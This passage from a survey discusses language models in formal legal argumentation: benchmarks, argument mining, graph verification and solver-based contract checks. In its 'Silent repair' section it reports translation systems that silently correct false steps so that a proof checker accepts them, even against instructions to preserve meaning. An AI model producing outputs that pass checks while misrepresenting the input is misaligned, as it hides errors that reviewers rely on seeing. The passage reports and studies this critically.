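Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested this on artificial credit card applications with ten possible factors. A language model wrote the descriptions, and the researchers kept only those from which a model could recover the intended factors. Each of the 50 test sets had ten precedents and five new cases, and the new cases had six to ten factors each. For comparison, the researchers also put all the cases into a single prompt, with or without instructions on how to argue from them.

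These are GPT-4o's results when rejection was the default. The second column gives the chance that a randomly chosen set of factors is relevant to the new case.

| Factors in the new case | Chance that a precedent is relevant | Single prompt | Single prompt with instructions | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.25% | 54% | 64% | 24% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 56% | 66% | 42% |
| 8 | 25% | 46% | 52% | 74% |
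| 9 | 50% | 36% | 22% | 84% |
| 10 | 100% | 18% | 28% | 98% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. Judging by the second column, much of the improvement may have a less encouraging explanation. The models tended to judge irrelevant precedents relevant. This bias causes many errors when the new case has six factors, because few precedents are relevant. With ten factors, every precedent is relevant, so a model that always answered "yes" would always be right. Real disputes are probably closer to the six-factor cases. According to Bench-Capon, typically no more than four or five of the 13 aspects tracked in HYPO applied to a case.

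A single wrong judgement about relevance can reverse the result. In the credit card illustration, suppose the model wrongly decides that the earlier approval is relevant. It then searches the description only for the new applicant's two factors and finds the limited credit history, so it leaves the insufficient income and long employment out of the record. With limited credit history as the approval's only recorded factor, the new case no longer attacks it. The approval then defeats the default argument, and the method approves the application. The facts that distinguished the precedent are now missing defeaters, which the engine cannot recover.

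The models were also unreliable at identifying factors. Even for relevant precedents, they found the correct set only about 80% of the time, although a model had already recovered it from the same descriptions with the same prompt.

The accuracy figures measure agreement with the result the formal method would give on perfectly coded cases. This result is not always the best one, because the method ignores whether a factor favours approval or rejection. Some of the single-prompt errors occurred because the model counted points for and against the applicant, which a bank might consider reasonable.

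Other work suggests that models reading uncoded precedents can give weight to differences that should not matter. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports that seeing approvable past cases, without their outcomes, made a model less likely to approve a new request. The model may have identified what the request lacked by comparison, whether or not the rules made it decisive. In CATO's terms, it would be finding distinctions without checking whether they were significant. The study also considers a simpler explanation, that good examples raise the standard for approval regardless of what the request lacks.

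### Looking for factors inside the models

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for factors in the numbers a model computes as it reads a text, instead of asking the model which factors the text contains. They used three small open models and all 26 of CATO's factors.

A language model wrote short passages, each expressing a chosen factor in two to four sentences. A second model labelled the passages independently, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without one. Human labels agreed with the models' on 217 of the 220 passages checked.

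The researchers then trained a *probe* for each factor. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates whether the factor is present from a model's internal activations, the numbers that one layer produces as the model processes a passage. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random passage with the factor above a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. At the best layer for each factor, the probes scored at least 0.998 on new passages in all three models.

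However, a classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words, with no language model, was also nearly perfect. The passages for each factor probably contain distinctive words, and the probes may be detecting those. The result shows that the activations contain information about the factors, but it is not good evidence that the models represent the legal concepts.

Zhang and Ashley also looked for the information in individual *features*, which are patterns of activation extracted from the model by a separate tool called a sparse autoencoder. A single well-chosen feature scored between 0.86 and 1.00, depending on the factor and the model. At the middle layer they tested, five chosen features averaged about 0.99, while five random ones averaged less than 0.6.

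Some features corresponded to more than one factor. In the smallest model, the best feature for "the information could be reverse-engineered" (F16) was also the best for "the defendant did reverse-engineer it" (F25). In IBP, the possibility of reverse engineering bears on whether the information was valuable, while actual reverse engineering bears on whether the defendant used the plaintiff's information and whether the means were improper. A tool that coded cases from this one feature could therefore attach a fact to the wrong issue, and an argumentation engine would not detect the error in the resulting argument.

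The published score does not rule this out. The shared feature scored 0.951 for F25, but F16 passages made up only about 3% to 4% of the examples it had to rank below the F25 passages. A feature that ranked all the other examples correctly but could not tell F25 from F16 would still score about 0.98. The probes that used all the activations scored too high to have confused the two often, although they may have relied on wording such as "could be" and "was".

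Reading factors from a court's opinion would be much harder, because an opinion contains many factors, some in dispute, and the evidence for one may be spread over several pages. Zhang and Ashley suggest testing the same probes on full opinions and on pairs of passages with similar wording but different legal facts. They also propose suppressing or amplifying a feature to see whether the model's answers change. This would help establish whether a model confuses "could" with "did" in its writing because of a shared feature.

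## Testing whether models can find defeated arguments

An argumentation engine computes exactly which arguments survive, but someone must first translate them into symbols. A lawyer could skip that step if a language model could read an argument and find the defeated parts itself. Researchers have tested this ability with puzzles that contain every relevant argument, so the answer follows from the text and requires no legal knowledge.

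*Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou, 2024) reports an early test of GPT-4o on 32 puzzles about an imaginary species, made from eight patterns of rules in four versions each. GPT-4o made seven errors, six of them on two patterns in which each claim holds by default but counts against the next. It made no errors on simple chains where one rule leads to another.

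### Witnesses who accuse each other of lying

In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) turned the same kind of conflict into puzzles about testimony. In one of the shortest, Alice says that the train is late and Bob says that Alice is lying. In the prompt, the researchers tell the model to believe witnesses unless there is testimony that they are lying, then ask whether to believe that the train is late.

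A program first generates a graph of arguments and attacks. Each argument has a witness's testimony as its premise and what the witness says as its conclusion, and each accusation of lying is an attack. The program then turns the graph into a puzzle in English, choosing from 474 names and 90 statements. Because the program can always generate new puzzles, a model cannot do well by memorizing published answers.

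In the easier set, the accusations form a single chain, and the model should believe the first witness only if the number of witnesses is odd. In the harder set, several chains can lead to the first witness. For example, Bob and Charlie both accuse Alice, and Dan accuses Charlie. Dan's testimony defeats Charlie's, but nobody accuses Bob, so the model should not believe Alice.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for the harder puzzles with the statements in random order.

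| Model | Single chain | Several chains | Several chains, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.38 | 74.57 | 83.35 |
| GPT-4o | 72.31 | 51.77 | 75.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.64 | 46.46 | 75.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.32 | 58.46 | 79.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.84 | 33.60 | 61.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.32 | 86.81 | 89.72 |

The right answer was "yes" for only 8.85% of the harder puzzles, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 91%, higher than every model in the last two columns.

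A seventh model, o1-preview, was the only one built specifically for reasoning. It solved all 75 of the single-chain puzzles it received, sometimes by using the pattern of odd and even numbers. Steging and colleagues then gave it 262 of the harder puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong. It answered 91.6% correctly, and in every wrong answer it accepted the first witness's testimony when it should not have.

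GPT-4o showed the same bias more strongly. The paper appears to have swapped the precision and recall columns for the unshuffled test, but together with the accuracy figure, they imply that GPT-4o answered "yes" to about 56% of the puzzles. In the example with Bob, Charlie and Dan, it reasoned that Dan had discredited Charlie and that Alice was therefore truthful. It mentioned Bob's accusation but did not use it to reach its conclusion. When the same puzzle began with Dan and ended with Alice, GPT-4o answered correctly.

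This mistake is worrying in a legal checker because the model accepted the conclusion even though the text included the defeater. GPT-4o-mini made a different mistake in the puzzle with only Alice and Bob. It answered that Alice should be believed because nothing supported Bob's accusation, although the prompt's rule gave Bob the benefit of the doubt.

The rule is slightly ambiguous because, read literally, it makes any testimony that Alice is lying a reason not to believe her, even if another witness discredits the accuser. But that reading would produce too many "no" answers, and the models' main problem was answering "yes" too often. All seven models date from 2024, so the scores matter less now than the types of mistake.

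### Teaching a model the engine's procedure

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, tried to train models to do the engine's computation. They generated 60,000 random frameworks for training and 2,000 for testing, each with 6 to 25 arguments. A model had to label every argument as in, out or undecided.

An argument is *in* if it belongs to the grounded extension, *out* if a member of that set attacks it, and *undecided* otherwise. Each training example included a worked solution that assigned the labels step by step, starting with the unattacked arguments.

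With step-by-step instructions but no training, Llama-3-8B found exactly the right set in 18% of the test frameworks, Qwen2.5-7B in 31% and GPT-4o in 54%. Training raised Llama's score to 95% and Qwen's to 97%.

The worked solutions helped most on frameworks with 26 to 35 arguments, which were larger than any in the training data. Qwen scored 68% on these after training on answers alone, 72% when the training examples also gave the result of each step, and 85% when they gave the reason for each result as well. Llama scored 58%, 66% and 80% with the same three kinds of training. This suggests that the models learned part of the procedure and did not only memorise what typical answers look like.

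The trained models still made mistakes that an engine would not. Some cited an attack that did not exist, changed an argument's label halfway through, or stopped before labelling every argument. An invented attack could lead a checker to reject a sound argument, and stopping early could leave a claim undecided even though the framework settles it.

The practical benefit is small because an ordinary program can compute the same sets from the same input without error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how to turn a real dispute into a framework, which is the part that takes a person's time.

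### A benchmark with premises and rules

The witness puzzles and the random frameworks treat each argument as a single unit, so they can show whether a model can detect that an argument fails, but not whether it can identify the faulty premise or step. ArgGYM, a benchmark published in September 2026, tests this with ASPIC+ problems made up of premises, strict and defeasible rules, and preferences. Most of the problems use meaningless symbols, such as *ko9 ⇒ ls2*.

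The benchmark has 1,440 problems, 120 for each of twelve tasks. In six, a model analyses a set of premises and rules, for example by listing everything that supports a claim. In the other six, it changes the set, for example by adding rules that defeat one claim or rescue another.

An engine provides the right answers or checks the model's. For tasks that ask the model to change the set, the engine adds the model's rules and recomputes which claims stand, so any solution that works can pass if it isn't too long. Deveci and colleagues also used a second engine, which agreed with the first on the status of every claim. When they rescored 625 answers on which the two engines might have differed, only three verdicts changed, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the results.

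The study covered 18 models, many of them at several levels of reasoning effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, completing 82.4% of the problems at high effort and 61.5% at low effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed 62.9%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 45.0%, and the smallest models completed almost none. The study did not include Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so some current models may do better than 82.4%.

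### Where support fails, and why

The *defeat diagnosis* task most closely resembles reviewing a memo. The model receives a claim that does not stand and must find every point where the claim's support fails. For each point, it names the attacked part, the defeater and the type of attack. If another argument attacks the defeater but fails, the model must also explain why the defeater survives.

Suppose a memo argues that John owns a bicycle because he bought it and, in any case, Mary told him he could keep it. The rules are:

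- r1: *bought ⇒ owner*
- r2: *Mary let him keep it ⇒ owner*
- r3: *price was €25 ⇒ not r1*
- r4: *bicycle was damaged ⇒ not r3*
- r5: *damage happened after the sale ⇒ not r4*

The premises include all the conditions of these rules, Mary's denial that she let John keep the bicycle, and a preference for her denial over John's account. The low price suggests bad faith and blocks the step from buying to owning. Damage might have explained the price, but it happened after the sale, so that explanation fails.

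The right diagnosis is that the claim is *overruled*, which means that every argument for it is defeated. There are two failure points:

| Where support fails | Defeater | Type of attack | Why the defeater survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1, the step from buying to owning | r3, the low price | Undercut | r5 defeats the point about damage |
| The premise that Mary let John keep the bicycle | Mary's denial | Undermining | No explanation needed |

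A complete answer must have all of this right. A partial answer to a problem like this one receives the score

0.60 × F + 0.15 × S + 0.25 × E

where S is 1 if the claim's status is correct and 0 otherwise. F measures the failure points, and E measures the explanations of why defeaters survive. Both are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's entries that are correct with the share of the correct entries that it found.

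If a model gets everything right except that it omits Mary's denial, every failure point it lists is correct, but it has found only one of the two. F is then 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, and the total score is 0.80. A lawyer relying on the list would think that the second reason still stood and that John owned the bicycle.

### Mostly right, but incomplete

Gemini 3.8 Flash had an average partial score of 93.6% on defeat diagnosis, but only 57.5% of its answers were fully correct. Since a fully correct answer scores 100%, the rest must have averaged about 85%. They usually got most of the diagnosis right but had at least one part wrong or missing.

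The table compares complete and partial scores, in percent, on all six analysis tasks. Partial scores are comparable only within a task, because each task has its own formula.

| Task | Gemini 3.8 Flash, complete | Gemini 3.8 Flash, partial | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, complete | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a plain description into symbols | 99.2 | 97.5 | 67.5 | 91.5 |
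| List the premises and rules behind a claim | 85.8 | 94.3 | 60.0 | 60.1 |
| Diagnose a defeat | 57.5 | 93.6 | 50.8 | 88.2 |
| Give the status of each claim | 61.7 | 97.1 | 34.2 | 89.7 |
| Apply other standards of acceptance | 98.3 | 99.8 | 15.8 | 72.2 |
| Predict the effects of new information | 86.7 | 98.3 | 46.7 | 83.0 |

The near-perfect translation result is less useful for law than it seems, because the descriptions come from a fixed set of sentence templates and legal prose is much less regular.

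On defeat diagnosis, Gemini 3.8 Flash was only seven points ahead of DeepSeek, although it was 37 points ahead on the whole benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly better than either, completing 60.8%. Extra reasoning did not help Gemini 3.8 Flash with diagnosis, where it completed 57.5% at low, medium and high effort, but its score on predicting the effects of new information rose from 53.3% at low effort to 86.7% at high. It may have repeatedly misunderstood something about the diagnosis task that longer reasoning could not correct, but the published results do not show which parts it got wrong.

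Deveci and colleagues classified the failed answers from 20 configurations of other models. On defeat diagnosis, about three quarters of these answers contained a wrong judgement. Another 22% made only correct judgements but left out something required. These omissions are especially hard for a reviewer to catch, because everything in the answer is correct.

Errors tended to cluster in the same problems. When asked for the status of each claim, models got more problems entirely right than they would have if each claim carried an independent risk of error. A lawyer who finds a model reliable on one memo therefore cannot assume it will be as reliable on the next.

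In 19 of the 20 configurations, models were less accurate on claims that took more steps to derive. In 16, they were less accurate on claims whose correct status was *undecided*, as happens when opposing arguments are evenly matched.

The gap between partial and complete success was also wider on more complex problems. On the same task, Qwen3.5-27B gave complete answers to 72.5% of problems in the first third of the benchmark but only 10.0% in the last third. Its partial score fell much less, from 95.1% to 84.5%. If the same pattern holds for legal documents, a model that reviews a one-page memo well could miss something in almost every long brief, even if most of its comments were right.

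To avoid this risk, some systems use a model only to prepare the input and let an engine decide which claims stand.

### The method for comparing arguments

Half of the benchmark's problems use the last-link method for comparing arguments and half use weakest-link. Last-link compares only the final rules, while weakest-link also compares the earlier steps.

A second setting determines when one set of rules or premises is weaker than another. A set is weaker under the *elitist* ordering if it contains an element weaker than everything in the other set, and under the *democratic* ordering if each of its elements is weaker than something in the other set. The prompt includes both settings whenever they could affect the answer.

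Many models did better on last-link problems than on weakest-link ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 92.9% of the last-link problems and 71.8% of the weakest-link ones, and Qwen3.5-27B completed 50.1% and 28.5%. Weakest-link problems may be harder because a model has to keep track of more comparisons.

The pattern does not hold for every task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 73.3% of defeat diagnoses with weakest-link but only 28.3% with last-link. The two halves of the benchmark also contain different problems, so the method may not be the only cause of the differences. In one task, a model must add preferences that produce a required result, and the weakest-link versions all require a preference between premises. No configuration solved more than 26.7% of these versions. But this task cannot explain all of Gemini's 21-point gap. Even if a model solved every last-link version and no weakest-link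 version, the task would add only about eight points to the overall difference.

Deveci and colleagues ran a small but fairer comparison by giving Qwen3.5-4B the same problems with the method switched. Switching 60 problems from weakest-link to last-link raised its success rate from 16.7% to 26.7%. Switching another 60 the other way lowered it from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference small enough to be chance.

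A lawyer who asks a chatbot which side has the better case usually won't specify a method. The benchmark does not test which method a model uses in that case.

### Training models to build attacks

An engine that scores answers can also help train a model. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and receives a reward when the engine accepts its answer. For four of the analysis tasks, including defeat diagnosis, a partly correct answer could also earn part of the reward.

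After training, the rate of complete success on 1,440 new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. On problems more complex than any in training, it rose from 6.2% to 38.4%, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the improvement. However, the result comes from a single training run.

Most of the gain was in tasks where the model had to build attacks or defences. Success on these six tasks rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, but success on the six analysis tasks rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. The model did not improve at listing the premises and rules behind a claim, and most of the gain in analysis came from tasks other than defeat diagnosis.

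The skill that improved most has limited use for checking a memo, because most construction tasks let the model invent rules. In one published example, the goal is to overturn the claim *au0*. The reference solution adds two strict rules that start from an existing premise. One concludes *not au0*, and the other blocks a rule that the argument for *au0* relies on. In a legal brief, both would be unsupported inferences, because their author wrote the rules to get the desired result. A model that is good at this task can identify what kind of rule would defeat a claim, which might help a lawyer decide what to search for, but establishing whether the law contains such a rule requires another source.

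The limit on length also makes some construction scores hard to interpret. A solution fails if it uses more than twice the smallest number of additions recorded in the benchmark. One pair of tasks has the same problems and goals, but the second version also permits new strict rules, which allow a shorter solution and so tighten the limit. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 86.7% on the first version and 60.0% on the second. Some of this drop may come from counterarguments that worked but were too long, and the extra length would matter little in court.

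#### Effects on reasoning in ordinary language

Deveci and colleagues also tested the trained model on benchmarks written in ordinary language. It improved a little on those with explicit rules, exceptions or priorities. Its score rose from 92.8% to 93.9% on BoardgameQA, which contains contradictory information and states which rule takes priority, and from 94.1% to 95.5% on LogicNMR, which uses default rules with exceptions. Both scores were already high, leaving little room to improve.

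The results were less encouraging on Belief-R, which tests whether a model withdraws a conclusion when new evidence undermines it. Both before and after training, the model almost never withdrew a conclusion when it should have. A legal checker with this weakness could read the exception that defeats an argument and still accept its earlier conclusion.

On LogicBench, another test of logical reasoning, the model's overall score hardly changed, but it did worse on questions about conclusions that new information can overturn. Accuracy fell by 6.7 points on one type of reasoning about exceptions and by 6.3 points on reasoning about which rule takes priority. Training on symbols therefore seems a poor substitute for training and testing on legal text, where exceptions and priorities often decide the case.

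## Turning legal prose into argument graphs

Unlike most benchmarks for language models, a legal brief doesn't spell out every argument or make clear which arguments attack which, so someone has to work out its structure before an engine can evaluate it. In *argument mining*, a program tries to do this automatically. It finds the arguments in ordinary text and produces an *argument graph*, whose nodes are statements and whose links show which statements support or attack others.

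### From sentences to links

Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, give a language model a separate prompt for each step. The main steps are:

1. Find the statements that belong to the argument and leave out the rest.
2. Identify the main conclusion.
3. Find the statements that support or attack the conclusion, then those that support or attack each of these, and so on.
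4. Decide whether premises work together or give independent reasons. If they work together, defeating one defeats the argument.
5. Supply the premises that the text leaves unstated.
6. Separate undercuts from attacks on the statements themselves.

A mistake at step 3 can reverse the outcome, as in this constructed passage:

> The tenant must pay for the broken window because the lease makes tenants liable for damage. But the lease exempts storm damage, and a neighbour reports that a storm broke the window. The neighbour was abroad that week.

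Argument A is that the tenant must pay. Argument B is that the storm exemption applies, which undercuts A. Argument C is that the neighbour was abroad, which undercuts B's inference from the neighbour's report to the storm. C has the unstated premise that someone abroad could not have seen the window break. Nothing attacks C, and C defends A against B, so the grounded extension is {A, C} and the tenant must pay.

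The program could easily link C to A instead of B, because "however" introduces an objection to A and the third sentence seems to continue it. Nothing would then attack B or C, so the grounded extension would be {B, C} and the engine would no longer accept that the tenant must pay. The result is the same if the program leaves out C's link or records C as support for B. All three graphs are well formed, and the engine evaluates each one correctly.

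Pirozelli and colleagues tested their system on 42 short arguments from a textbook. It found the main conclusion in 92.5% of them and got 80.57% of the links right, counting only arguments in which it had found at least two of the textbook's statements. If each link had an independent 80.57% chance of being right, all the links in a five-link graph would be right about a third of the time.

On a collection of longer student essays, the system's F1 score for links was 0.41 out of 100. The score rose to 22.88 when people had already marked the statements. The system had to select exactly the same words as the human annotators, so the first score was low partly because it cut sentences in different places. The graphs also varied considerably when Pirozelli and colleagues ran the system again on the same text.

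### Errors in reading court judgments

In *A Multi-Agent LLM Pipeline for Argument Mining on Legal Judgments*, Banihashemi tested a similar system on ten judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union about state aid given through taxation. Five agents, each a language model with its own prompt, worked in sequence to find the argumentative sentences, separate premises from conclusions, classify premises as factual or legal, assign argument schemes, and link the statements.

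The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the better of the two models. In the last column, each agent received correct input from the human annotations instead of the previous agents' output.

| Task | Whole pipeline | Correct input |
|---|---|---|
| Premise or conclusion | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Factual or legal premise | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Argument scheme | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Support links | 0.43 | 0.48 |
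| Attack links | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Errors build up along the pipeline, because a sentence that the first agent misses never reaches the later ones. This affected Gemma, the weaker model, more. But early errors explain little of the trouble with links, since the linking agent did poorly even with correct input.

The scores for attack links are based on only 21 examples, compared with 559 for support links, so the difference between 0.06 and 0.00 means little. Attacks may be rare because the annotations cover the court's findings but not the parties' submissions. The near-total failure to identify them still matters for a checker, because Dung's method uses only attacks to decide which arguments to accept. If it receives almost no attacks, it will accept almost every argument.

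In early tests, Banihashemi found that the linking agent could also skip steps, connecting a premise directly to a distant conclusion. The prompt therefore warns against linking the European Commission's knowledge of some aid directly to the dismissal of a cross-appeal. A checker given such a link could report an unsupported inference even though the judgment contained the missing steps.

### How far lawyers agree on the structure

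These scores treat one human annotation as the right answer, but lawyers often disagree about how an argument fits together. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the collection Banihashemi used, two legal experts had a kappa of 0.95 on which sentences were argumentative and 0.93 on which premises appealed to a rule. Their kappa was only 0.46 on which premises interpreted a legal text, and 0.00 on which premises placed a situation in a legal category.

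Annotators can agree even less on links than on labels. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (Brena, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), two law students annotated 42 tax opinions about corporate reorganisations, and both independently annotated ten of them. Under strict matching of their statements, kappa for direct support links was between 0.02 and 0.12. With looser matching it rose to 0.36, and to about 0.59 when links through intermediate statements also counted. The students often agreed on where an argument started and ended but divided the middle differently.

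The students agreed least about unstated steps. In one comparison, two students could each have inserted an intermediate conclusion at 64 places. One did so at 9 and the other at 16, but they chose the same place only twice, about as often as if they had chosen at random. This is a serious problem for detecting unsupported inferences, because whether a gap exists depends on how many steps the annotator thinks the author left unstated.

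Some disagreement between annotators comes from the categories themselves. A clause can be both the conclusion of one argument and a premise of the next, as Liepiņa, Galloni and colleagues note in their survey, *Legal Argument Mining*. For *Argumentative Analysis of Legal Rulings* (2025), Giacchetta, Bernardi and colleagues asked legal experts to sort passages from 20 Italian rulings into types of argument, such as textual or ethical. Agreement between senior and junior annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.17 for criminal cases and 0.27 for civil ones. The types came from a theory of American constitutional law, and the researchers suspect that they fit Italian judgments badly.

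The rest of the model's links may therefore be reasonable despite its support-link score of 0.43. The differences can still matter, because two reasonable graphs can give different winners. A cautious checker could run the engine on several graphs of the same memo and report to the lawyer whether the conclusion holds in all of them.

### CAF-Gen and the Carneades framework

*CAF-Gen* (Bąba and Chudziak, June 2026) used language models to add detail to argument graphs for the Carneades framework, which distinguishes three kinds of premise. An *ordinary premise* needs support, an *assumption* holds until someone questions it, and an *exception* defeats the argument if someone establishes it. In the contract case, offer and acceptance are ordinary premises and insanity is an exception.

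Carneades also assigns each statement a *proof standard*, the test that the arguments for it must meet. "Scintilla of evidence" requires only some argument for the statement. "Preponderance of the evidence" requires the arguments for it to outweigh those against, and "beyond reasonable doubt" is stricter. When the evidence in the contract case is evenly balanced, the claim of insanity fails the preponderance standard and the contract stands, as the law requires.

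CAF-Gen has two agents, both running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Creator turns a simple graph into a Carneades graph by choosing the kinds of premise, proof standards and argument schemes. The Reviewer checks for missing fields, bad links and inappropriate choices. If the Reviewer reports an error or warning, the Creator revises the graph, for up to five rounds.

Bąba and Chudziak ran CAF-Gen on 402 persuasive student essays. People had already marked the claims, the premises and the links between them, so CAF-Gen did not have to identify these itself, the task that caused the most trouble with the court judgments. The Reviewer accepted 34.6% of the graphs on the first attempt and 91.3% within five rounds.

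These percentages measure how often one copy of Gemini approved another's work, not how many graphs were correct, and no large set of correct Carneades graphs exists for comparison. Repeated attempts alone could also produce most of the rise. If every version had a 34.6% chance of approval regardless of feedback, about 88% of essays would pass within five attempts. Bąba and Chudziak also compared the first and final graphs for ten essays themselves and judged the final one better every time, which is better evidence that the feedback helped.

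CAF-Gen's accepted graphs kept 99.1% of the links in the original annotations. Only 67.1% of the links in these graphs were in the originals, so CAF-Gen added about one link for every two it kept.

Bąba and Chudziak regard most of the changes they examined as improvements. In an essay about student housing, CAF-Gen used two other statements to build an argument for an isolated claim, that both kinds of accommodation have benefits. In an essay about money, it merged the claim that saving part of one's earnings is essential with the claim that there is no choice but to save for some time. Both changes make the essays tidier, but similar changes would be risky in a legal memo. An added argument could supply support that the author never gave, and merging similar claims could combine two legal tests.

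### Using a language model to verify the graph

In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (October 2026), the same researchers, Bąba and Chudziak, tested how well a language model does the Reviewer's job. They started with 112 short texts whose argument graphs people had annotated, and converted the graphs to a Carneades format. They then made 404 copies, each with one of four types of defect. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed every original and every copy three times, for a total of 1,548 reviews.

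| Defect | Defective graphs | Flagged in at least one review | Flagged in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required field missing | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Two items with the same identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to an item that does not exist | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Statements that support each other in a circle | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The model missed very few defects, although the graphs were small, with three to ten nodes. But it raised false alarms on 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict changed between identical requests for 6.2% of the correct graphs. An ordinary program finds all four defects without false alarms in about a millisecond, while the model took nearly three seconds.

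The false alarms were more common in graphs with exceptions (13.8%) than in those without (5.6%). The model sometimes treated an exception as support for the argument. In a legal pipeline, a reviewer that makes this mistake could send back a correctly recorded exception to be changed, and the revised graph might then lack the defeater.

All four defects concern the form of the graph. The mistaken graph of the broken window has none of them, so it would pass the program's checks. The experiment does not show whether the model would notice that C's link goes to the wrong argument. The high detection rates therefore do not measure how well a model can compare a graph with its text.

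Bąba and Chudziak propose arranging the checks in layers. An ordinary program would first check the graph's form. An argumentation engine would then translate the graph into ASPIC+ and compute which claims stand. A language model would judge only what remains, such as whether the graph matches the text. Models would debate the uncertain cases, and people would settle any left unresolved. This division of work is sensible, but Bąba and Chudziak have not yet built the engine layer or tested the whole arrangement.

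Under the proposal, the engine would flag a graph if its main claim came out defeated or undecided, and a language model would then look for a mistake in the graph. This step needs care in a legal checker, because a correct graph of a faulty memo may have a defeated main claim. If the model revises the graph until the claim stands, it removes the error that the lawyer needed to see.

### Silent repair

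A translating model can also repair an argument without being prompted to. In the parking memo, for example, the model could supply the rule missing from "deterrent, therefore penalty", and the checker would then not flag the gap.

In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) deliberately have a model fill in an argument's missing steps. They give it a premise, a claim and the known relationship between them, then ask for the steps that connect the two. For example, getting from "the weather report predicts rain" to "you should take an umbrella" requires an unstated rule about what to do when the report predicts rain. This is reasonable for reconstructing what an author meant, but it is the wrong starting point for a checker, which has to find out whether the claim follows at all.

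The best evidence that translation systems correct errors without being asked comes from mathematics, where a computer can often settle whether a translated statement is true. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) took 12,784 steps from correct solutions and had a model alter each one to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Another program then tried to prove or refute the translations. If it could prove the translation of a false step, the translator had probably corrected the error silently.

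In one example, a false step concerned a number *x* for which 3 to the power of *x* is 5. The translator declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies that equation, so any conclusion about *x* follows, and the false step became provable. When the translator was given the correct version of the step, it correctly declared *x* to be a real number.

All four specialised translators made many silent corrections. Goedel, which was best at translating correct steps, also made the most. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training a system to produce provable statements teaches it to fix errors as a side effect. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made silent corrections less often.

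Telling a model to keep the errors may not be enough. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged 18 of 1,038 correct steps to be unfaithfully translated, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps, more than ten times the rate. A common cause was a small slip by the student, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes did not match. Lean rejected the faithful translation, so the system kept revising until Lean accepted one, even though its prompt instructed it to preserve the student's meaning. CAF-Gen has a similar loop, in which the Creator revises until the Reviewer accepts the result.

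Silent repair has therefore been demonstrated in mathematics and is plausible in law, where its frequency is unknown. CAF-Gen's extra links show that models add structure to arguments, but Bąba and Chudziak did not test whether the additions repaired bad arguments.

A possible safeguard is to translate the formal version back into prose, formalise that prose again and compare the two formal versions. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) tests this on legal rules. This check may miss a repair made in the first translation, because the new prose would describe the repaired argument and the two formal versions could match. A simpler precaution is to label every premise the model supplies and accept it only if the rule store contains it.

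Researchers could measure the problem in law by adapting the mathematical test. They would take sound legal passages, introduce an error into one step of each, and check whether the error still appears in the graph. A lawyer would have to confirm that each altered step was wrong, since no program can prove or refute a legal claim the way Lean can check a proof.

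## Translating contracts and statutes into logic

A logic solver is a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. Unlike checks that build argument graphs, this method has someone translate a contract or statute into formulas, and the solver tests whether a statement about the document follows from them. The test is exact but stricter than lawyers usually are, so it can reject sound legal reasoning as well as unsound reasoning.

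### How a solver tests a statement

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, compare ways of testing statements about confidentiality agreements. They call the contract text P and the statement H, and define three results:

- *Entailment*: P and not-H cannot both be true.
- *Contradiction*: P and H cannot both be true.
- *Neutral*: the text does not settle whether H is true.

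Their solver, Z3, either finds a situation in which all its formulas are true or establishes that there is none.

In one of their examples, the recipient may use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement to test is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. A simplified translation, for any use *u*, is:

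- P: *allowed(u) → disclosure purpose(u)*
- H: *allowed(u) → stated purpose(u)*
- not-H: for at least one use *u*, *allowed(u)* is true and *stated purpose(u)* is false

Suppose a company gives a contractor its customer list to plan a mailing, but the agreement never mentions mailings. Planning the mailing is an allowed use and serves the purpose of the disclosure, but it is not a stated purpose. P and not-H are both true here, so P does not entail H. P and H can also both be true, for example if the agreement does mention the mailing, so P does not contradict H and the result is neutral.

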